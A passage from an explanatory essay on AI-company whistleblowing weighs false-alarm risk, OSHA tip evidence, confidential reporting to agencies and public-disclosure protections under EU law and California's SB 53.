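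An honest employee may also be wrong. Someone who sees a failed safety test may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. If anyone at a large company can publish, such mistakes are likely to reach the public. Suppose 200 employees see a harmless test result and each, independently, has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a serious danger. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that person posts a warning, the public will hear only from the employee who misunderstood.

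The available evidence suggests that most additional reports are not false alarms. In the OSHA study, the extra tips led OSHA to carry out about 14% more inspections and find 21% more violations. In health care, where whistleblowers can expect larger rewards, Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous shareholder suits than in other industries. But the OSHA tips went to inspectors who could visit the workplace and check them, which people who see a post on X usually can't do.

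These arguments for secrecy apply mainly to publication. An agency could receive the information in confidence and ask the company whether it had fixed the problem. None of the arguments justifies a lifelong ban on criticism, since former employees can give their opinion of a company without revealing anything secret.

It is harder to say what employees should do if the authorities don't act on their report. The signatories of the 2024 letter thought employees should then be free to go public. EU law protects people who publicly disclose a violation after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when they have good reason to believe it poses an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 has no such provision, so a Californian researcher whose report goes unanswered would have to rely on other laws or risk losing their job.
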